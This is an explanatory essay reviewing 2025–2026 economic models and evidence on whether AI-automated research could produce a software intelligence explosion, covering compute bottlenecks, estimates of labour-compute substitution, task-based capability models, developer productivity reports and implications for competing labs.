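Davidson's newest reply to sceptics, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), accepts that much of the measured efficiency gain may have come from better training data. Developers have filtered text from the internet, paid experts for demonstrations and turned existing software into training exercises. These methods all draw on what people already know, so once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better data from scratch.

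New methods cause a similar problem. Today's AI learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. A technique that AI invents comes with no such material, so AI may be worse at using its own techniques than ones humans invented.

Davidson argues that these obstacles would slow progress without stopping its acceleration. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. This holds as long as the obstacles slow every step by the same proportion. But the argument does not fully address the possibility that past gains from data have inflated the estimate of r. Suppose that half of past gains came from better data, and that gains from data now arrive half as fast. For the same research effort, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would no longer accelerate.

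Outside critics think the shortage of data is a problem from the start. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports the view of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI. He says that AI needs data to master research on new models, so the shortage will definitely slow an explosion. Davidson told the site that the market economy would find a way around the shortage. Spending money on data helps more before full automation, when there are still human experts to hire, than after AI has overtaken them.

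Davidson takes more seriously the problem that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, as the transformer does compared with the LSTM. He says that if software progress were half as fast with constant training compute, r would halve, which could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

How much this lowers the forecast depends on whether the earlier adjustment of 9/16 already includes it. If it does, replacing 9/16 with one half changes little and leaves a median r of about 1.1. If the halving applies in addition to the 9/16, the median falls to 0.6, and only about 27% of the range remains above 1. OpenAI's 16-month figure can't be used to tell which case is right, because it measures progress at a fixed level of performance, which needed less and less hardware as methods improved. A better test would measure progress among algorithms developed and used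 at a single scale.

### More chips or an earlier start

Neither paper models a rival, but the equations can be applied to two teams. A fixed stock of chips limits how many AI researchers a team can run. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a laboratory's chips perform 10²¹ FLOP a second and each AI researcher needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to match a human expert, so the laboratory can run the equivalent of a million human experts. A rival with the same software and twice the chips can run the equivalent of two million.

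In their equation, the number of AI researchers then depends on chips as well as on software. With the median inputs, doubling the chips that run AI researchers makes progress 2^0.3 (about 1.23) times as fast. Doubling the chips for experiments has the same effect. Doubling both makes progress 1.52 times as fast, which cuts the time needed for a given amount of progress by about a third.

The table applies this to two teams that start with equally good software when they reach full automation. It shows how long each then takes to make three years' worth of progress, and how much earlier the smaller team must start to finish at the same time. Only the initial speed-up varies.

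| Initial speed-up | Smaller team | Team with twice the chips | Head start needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 26 months | 13.5 months |
| 8 | 10 months | 6.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 32 | 2.5 months | 1.6 months | 26 days |

A faster takeoff makes an early start more valuable relative to extra chips. A team that reaches full automation four months before a rival with twice the chips would narrowly win in the median case. It would win easily if the speed-up were 32, and lose by more than nine months if it were 2. The same team may have both advantages, since more chips also help a developer reach full automation first.

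An early start also opens a large gap in ability. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubles about every three months before full automation, so a team with a three-month lead at that stage has software twice as good. In their median case, a team that automates research three months before an equally equipped rival has software more than 400 times as good when the rival automates too. (This counts better software as an equivalent number of extra AI researchers.) Nine months later, the gap would have shrunk to about ninefold, with the leader closer to the limits of software.

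Rivals might not notice such a gap in time. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power outdated for the leading developers, and that outsiders find software progress hard to observe. A government that tracked only chips could find that two laboratories had equal numbers and miss that one had already automated its research.

The leader's advantage would also be unusually easy to lose. With no new chips, all of its gains would come from software, so a rival that stole its latest model and training methods would get most of those gains at once. If the rival had more chips, it could run more copies of the leader's AI researchers than the leader could.

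## Whitfill and Wu's test: can research labour replace chips?

Davidson and Houlden's formula sets σ at 1, so more AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips. Sceptics object that a new training method has to run on chips before anyone knows whether it works, so extra researchers could be left waiting for the same machines. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious this bottleneck is, using what four AI companies paid for people and computing power. They got opposite answers depending on what they counted as an input to research.

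### What depends on σ

In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ,

where K is compute for research, L is research labour and θ is a constant. As in Forethought's equations, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. F combines the two inputs with elasticity σ, giving compute a weight of γ and labour a weight of 1 − γ.

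Once AI can replace a human researcher, labour becomes H + A × K_inf / c. H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of software. Better algorithms then add researchers, but K stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

- **σ above 1:** λ must exceed β. This is the condition that would apply if research needed no experiments at all.
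- **σ equal to 1:** (1 − γ) × λ must exceed β, because only labour's share of the gains feeds back into research.
- **σ below 1:** β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

The last condition is very demanding because, when scarce compute caps research output, progress can keep accelerating only if the problems get easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

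### What wages and chip prices reveal

If a company minimises its costs, the way its mix of inputs responds to their relative prices reveals σ. With w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the model implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ with a regression, which finds the value that best fits the data, and allow each company its own constant. The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, although these periods add up to only 25 years.

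This baseline model treats a FLOP of research compute as equally useful in every year. But a test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also try a model in which the input is the number of experiments near the frontier,

E = x × K/T,

where T is the compute that goes into training the company's models. The factor x measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the regression becomes

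ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + a constant.

The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Baseline model | Frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
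| Price ratio predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the frontier-experiments model they are close to perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. (In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) Random error in the data doesn't explain the disagreement. Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu get by simulating uncertainty in their figures, 0.66 and 0.42, each main estimate is more than two standard errors from 1.

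The baseline result is less secure than the first row suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, its margin of error includes values well below 1. The paper describes its checks as giving similar results, but changing the compute prices moves σ to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. The estimate can easily shift in this direction. For example, if better software counts as making compute cheaper, companies were responding to a larger fall in price, so the same increase in compute per researcher implies a lower σ.

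### Why one assumption reverses the answer

Suppose wages stay constant while the price of compute falls tenfold, and companies respond by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute. A tenfold change in relative prices has led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so σ is 2.

Now suppose that training runs have also grown 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. Each researcher's compute now covers a tenth as many of these experiments. A hundredfold rise in the cost of an experiment has led to only a tenfold cut in the number per researcher, so σ is 0.5, even though the companies have done the same thing in both calculations.

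Whitfill and Wu's estimates of research compute are another problem. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call research compute their coarsest variable and warn that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong", because the fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments constant.

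If K is always a third of T, compute per researcher on the left-hand side of the regression rises with the training compute on the right. Once the regression holds T constant, K is constant too, so only headcount can vary on the left. A σ near zero then means that headcount did not follow relative prices, which may have little to do with how much researchers need experiments.

This also weakens one argument for the frontier-experiments model. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute (T) to the regression should not change the estimate if the baseline model is correct. But since they calculated K from T, any error in T affects both sides of the regression, so adding T would change the estimate even if the baseline model were correct.

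The one-third ratio may also be far off. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which would make research compute more than nine times training compute, though the two figures may define "training" differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year, because the constant would absorb it, but nobody has shown that it was.

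Whitfill and Wu list many other limits:

- Their headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers.
- Financial statements cover wages at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The other wages come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources.
- They use cloud rental prices for compute and partly guess which chips each company was using.
- When a company released no major model in a year, they repeat the previous year's training compute.
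- Something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, might raise both wages and the use of compute. Predicting the price ratio from local wages is their attempt to deal with this, and it changes little.

Even a perfect estimate from these years would be hard to apply to a takeoff. In the companies' data, compute became more plentiful relative to people. Full automation would cause a much larger shift in the other direction, making research labour plentiful relative to compute.

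### Can small experiments replace large ones?

A central question in the dispute, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether key improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a developer can test far more ideas on the same chips.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson suggests that AI researchers could do a lot with a fixed stock of chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and making every part of the software more efficient. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This is only a guess, but it suggests that better researchers get more out of the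 same chips, an effect that estimates of σ based on headcount miss.

Davidson's best historical argument against a σ close to zero is that progress in algorithms did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If σ were close to zero, research output should have fallen along with the number of experiments, however many researchers companies hired.

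However, some of this progress may not have come from research. Epoch AI reports an analysis in which most of the measured efficiency gain between the LSTM and a modern transformer came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales, and training runs kept growing, so steady past progress is weaker evidence that researchers can do without large experiments.

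There are also examples of ideas that need to be tested at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and says that many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. Other ideas look bad in small tests but work in large ones. Training on human ratings and training models to reason step by step would probably have been of little use with a model as weak as GPT-2, but became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Somebody could have had either idea much earlier but had no way to find out that it worked.

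Davidson also argues that better software lets both experiments and AI researchers run on less compute. This would change the equation itself. Both inputs to F would grow in proportion to A, so F would too, whatever the value of σ. Explosive growth would again require only that λ exceeds β.

Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model rules this out, because better software also makes the frontier model more capable, and new experiments have to be run near that frontier. A tenfold gain in efficiency would then produce ten times as many AI researchers but no more near-frontier experiments. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, research output would rise only 1.8-fold instead of tenfold. A developer willing to delay building a more capable model could avoid this for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and reducing the compute they need, which would leave more for experiments.

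### How high is the ceiling?

A σ slightly below 1 may hardly matter in practice. Davidson starts with an estimate that critics have applied to AI, about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. He thinks σ is higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because organisations with time to reorganise find ways to use an abundant input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

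The table shows the largest factor by which unlimited research labour could multiply research output if compute stays fixed. The middle column uses Forethought's assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. The last column uses the same formula but gives compute a weight of two thirds.

| σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling if compute has a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
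| 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | None | None |

The two-thirds weight comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of what leading laboratories spend on researchers and research compute. In a competitive market, this share should equal compute's weight at the current mix of inputs.

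The weight on compute makes a large difference to Davidson's case. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, which with equal weights rules out any σ below about 0.77. With two thirds of the weight on compute, his lower value of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only 7.6. He would then have to raise his estimate of σ or accept that compute limits research sooner than he thought.

A compute bottleneck can prevent an explosion even at σ = 1, where labour and compute are not strong complements and there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a compute share of two thirds cuts the returns to software research to a third of what they would be if labour were the only input, which puts all their estimates below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for experiments, but gave labour and compute equal weight. With their median values for λ and β, lowering labour's weight from one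 half to one third reduces r from 1.2 to 0.8.

The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress on that scale.

### What newer evidence adds

No experiment has settled the value of σ. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings "inconclusive". Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from GATE instead.

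Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier would be expensive because it needs enough chips for a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that many.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents in place of human researchers to save money. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

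Such a survey may not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone would raise output by 33% at σ = 0.5, 41% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 2, and few managers could tell these apart. A question about ten times as many researchers would work better, since output would rise 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 4.3-fold, but managers would have to imagine something further from their experience.

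METR (2026) has begun to measure the costs of research directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR also counts the cost of running AI agents and experiments, and looks for the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. It does not estimate σ, and experiments on such a small model are cheap, so the results can't show whether frontier research is different.

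Newer company data will also need a different regression. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of a company's research compute now counts as labour, so a study that put all of it under K would get the wrong answer.

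### What each result means for rivals

If a leader has two units each of research compute and research labour, a rival with one unit of compute needs more labour to match the leader's research output. With equal weights and the baseline estimate of σ = 2.58, the rival needs 1.6 times the leader's labour. At σ = 1, it needs twice the leader's labour, and at σ = 0.5 or below, no amount of labour is enough.

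If research labour can easily replace chips, then a smaller developer has a chance against the leader, provided its AI researchers are much better or cheaper to run. Chips still help the leader, because AI researchers run on them too.

If research labour and chips are strong complements, the developer with more chips keeps its advantage even if its researchers are no better. In the frontier-experiments model, if the leader has twice its rival's chips and trains a model twice as large, each experiment takes twice as much compute, so the leader can run no more experiments than its rival. Its software improves no faster, but it still has twice the training compute, and the rival can't make up the difference by adding researchers.

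Being the first to automate research would also give a much smaller advantage. In Forethought's median case, a three-month head start turns a twofold software lead into a lead of more than 400-fold. With σ near zero and no new chips, the extra AI researchers would mostly wait for experiments, and the lead would stay near twofold.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that a follower can't avoid the bottleneck just by copying what the leader's experiments have already shown, since MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Companies with many chips can also copy the discoveries of those with few, especially when the smaller companies release their models openly.

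## Models of 2026 that separate efficiency from capability

Forethought's models and Whitfill and Wu's both treat AI research labour as a single quantity, so ten times as many AI researchers provide ten times as much research labour of every kind. Tadepalli, of GovAI, objects that more researchers can't always make up for a lack of ability. Applied to people, the same equations imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

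Tadepalli separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both.

### The task model

The level of AI technology, A, rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

R is research output and δ is a constant. As in Forethought's equations, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The new part is how R depends on A. A fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips, Z, share out a large number of research tasks. People can do all of them. AI can do a share α, and on those tasks one unit of compute produces ν units of work. Both improve with the technology:

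α = 1 − A^(−μ) and ν = c × A^η.

If μ is 1, for example, doubling A halves the share of tasks that only people can do. That share never reaches zero, so research is never fully automated. If η is 1, doubling A also doubles the work each chip can do.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. Let X = ν × Z be the total amount of AI labour, counted in human researchers. If the developer assigns people and chips in the best way, research output is

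R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is at most X/(L + X). Beyond that point, people have to help with tasks that AI can do, and R is simply L + X. The table applies this rule with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. Output from the human researchers alone is 1.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
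| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour increases output by about a third, and no amount of AI labour raises output above 5.9. People still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits output however many copies of the AI are running. Many weak AI researchers therefore can't replace a strong one.

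Output also stalls if AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. When there is only as much AI labour as human labour, output is 2.0 whether AI can do half of the tasks or nearly all of them, because a more capable AI spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only source of additional AI researchers when the stock of chips is fixed.

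The conditions for an explosion follow from these two limits. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). If AI labour is the limit, R eventually grows as A^η, so growth speeds up only if λη is greater than β. If the human-only tasks are the limit, R can grow no faster than A^(μ/(1−σ)), so growth speeds up only if λμ is greater than (1−σ)β. Dividing gives two returns, both of which must exceed 1:

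- Efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β, are the r of Forethought's models, applied to the compute that runs AI.
- Capability returns, r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β), are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Forethought's model starts from full automation, so an explosion requires only the efficiency condition. Tadepalli shows that an explosion can happen without full automation if the share of work that only humans can do shrinks fast enough.

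The objection about first-year students still partly applies to this model. Within a single task, the model treats an AI that does outstanding work the same as one that does adequate work very efficiently. AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue would therefore appear only as an efficiency gain.

### How time horizons enter

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, in four steps:

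1. Rank tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them.
2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
3. Weight each task by its length, so that a ten-hour task counts for ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. Assume that the share of all work in tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−k), once T is above four hours.

METR's own test tasks give k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. Growth in training compute caused part of that, and would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% attributed to software. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading laboratories, grew by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Capability returns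 are then

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86),

which Tadepalli reports as 3.45.

The least certain input is k. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. METR has already put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so estimates of further gains depend on a part of the curve with almost no data. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have a clear scope, unlike much research.

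If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, the lowest value Tadepalli considers, has a similar effect. Either change alone leaves capability returns above 1, but both together would lower them to about 0.5.

### A result on the borderline

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth that average 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Efficiency returns are then 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

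| | Best estimates | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the best estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency returns are too low for one in 37%, only capability returns in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations.

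Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for finding out which measurement matters. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

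At the best estimates, the "explosion" would also be gradual for a long time. When the lower return is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually makes progress only about 5% faster. The calibration doesn't date any of this. The same estimates imply that a regulator could prevent the explosion by lowering efficiency returns by about 6%.

The model's largest omission is compute for training and experiments, so it can't represent the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Tadepalli calculates that counting experiment compute as a research input would raise the growth of research effort from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and put efficiency returns at 0.8. This value is one end of Tadepalli's range, but it means a reasonable change in the accounting is enough to reverse the result.

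Tadepalli's output formula can be used to compare two developers, although Tadepalli doesn't model a race. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks and each developer has ten times as much AI labour as human labour. Doubling one developer's chips raises its research output by about 83%, while doubling its human staff raises it by 9%. If AI can do only half of the tasks and AI labour is 1,000 times human labour, doubling the chips adds less than 1%, while doubling the staff almost doubles output. Efficiency has the lower return in most simulations, so the model mostly favours the developer with more chips in the long run. A developer with scarce chips and excellent people would do better if capability were the obstacle.

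### Breaking the feedback into measurable parts

Cunningham and colleagues use fewer assumptions about how research works. They draw AI development as a network in which each arrow from an input to an output has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the strengths of the loops gives the total feedback.

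For example, suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.3%. This loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If 1% better algorithms also directly speed up further discoveries by 0.2%, the total is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. This total corresponds to the feedback exponent φ, so it must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

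To compare this condition with data, they rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms and research inputs both improved or grew about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
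- **The effect of capability on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence for this. The condition holds if it exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

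A different calculation supports the same conclusion. If the amount of AI labour depends on capability as well as on compute, the effect on research effort equals a parameter between 0.15 and 0.3 multiplied by the share of R&D spending spent on running AI researchers. Even if the parameter is 0.3, that share would have to exceed half. Laboratories don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

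The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the 9% estimate is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point.

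In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason is that the effect of capability on research is rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years may understate the current feedback. The calibration also leaves out the economic loop, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data.

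Other mechanisms could end an acceleration soon after it started. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, and the parts it can't improve will then limit the total improvement. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements early but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

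The 2026 models also separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the economy. Coding and optimisation are easy to check automatically, so progress in them may speed up first. A developer could then be far ahead of its rivals in automated research while its products were only a little better than theirs.

A more serious limit arises if good algorithms need large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in their appendix, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by whichever is smaller, T or the quality of the algorithms. If T is fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become. They add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep buying chips. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers might look for algorithms that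 work well in smaller runs.

### Why estimates of software progress disagree

Both calibrations depend on the rate of software progress, for which published estimates differ enormously. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency must improve more than 2.4-fold a year to outpace growth in research staff. Several estimates in the table are close to that threshold.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Reported by |
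|---|---|---|
| Changes in model design that help equally at every scale, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1-fold | Tadepalli |
| Changes in model design, extrapolated to training runs of 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold | Epoch AI |
| Training compute for a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | Tadepalli |
| Compute to reach a fixed performance in the main training stage, 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | Tadepalli |
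| Compute to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | Tadepalli |
| The whole training process | 3.5-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| The whole training process, as a best guess | 10-fold | Epoch AI |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The common figure of about threefold a year covers only the main stage of training, whereas Epoch AI's tenfold also includes later stages, such as training models to reason. Both figures measure training, but the number of AI researchers in Tadepalli's model depends on the compute needed to run an AI model. The direct estimate of how quickly that requirement falls comes from the prices of a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among three training estimates, including the 1.1-fold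 figure.

Much higher figures usually measure prices. The price of a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. But those declines partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins and the use of large models to train small ones, which shifts costs from running a model to training it.

The statistics are also weak. Epoch AI found that published estimates of efficiency growth, including their error margins, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One method fits a line through models that reach the same score with less and less compute. There are often only a few such models, and the method has occasionally produced absurd results of up to 30,000-fold a year. Another method fits an equation to many models but assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date. Dropping that assumption could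 reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that changes in design can explain so much, and thinks better data and larger training runs account for much of it. A direct comparison of two models implies slower progress, of two to five times a year. The recent model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

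In Tadepalli's model, twofold progress a year would give efficiency returns of 0.8, and fivefold progress would give 1.9. Even this narrower range therefore leaves open whether an explosion would occur.

### What developers report

Developers could supply the missing measure of how much AI speeds up research, but most of what they publish is self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has the most detailed figures:

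- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits.
- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview made people's output four times as large as it would be without AI.
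- In a test of making training code for a small model run faster, Claude went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. Choosing what to work on is harder to measure than performance on the training-code test, which has a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview did better than the person 64% of the time, but Anthropic had chosen moments when the person did badly, and another Claude model judged the answers.

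METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

The amount of code is also hard to interpret. METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers an engineer who spends half the day coding and needs a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code. Even if coding took no time, this engineer could at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are writing code that would not have been worth writing before, or that code can partly replace other work.

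Anthropic also sorted its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, and said in September that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli could not use these figures to measure capability because Anthropic published only overall shares. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, says that by the company's own measurements it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a step towards an AI researcher that works under human supervision.

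In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside assessment of how much a developer's AI progress had sped up. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for overall progress in capabilities. METR's estimate falls to about 1.7 without the newest internal models, which outsiders cannot test.

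Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That exceeds the roughly tenfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold required over 16 points, but the newer models presumably score higher, which raises the required gain. The recent doubling would meet the threshold only if the new model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. Even then, the doubling would have to apply to research as a whole, and METR's central estimate is that overall progress has not even doubled. Either the staff greatly overestimate their gains, or much of what they produce adds little to the next model.

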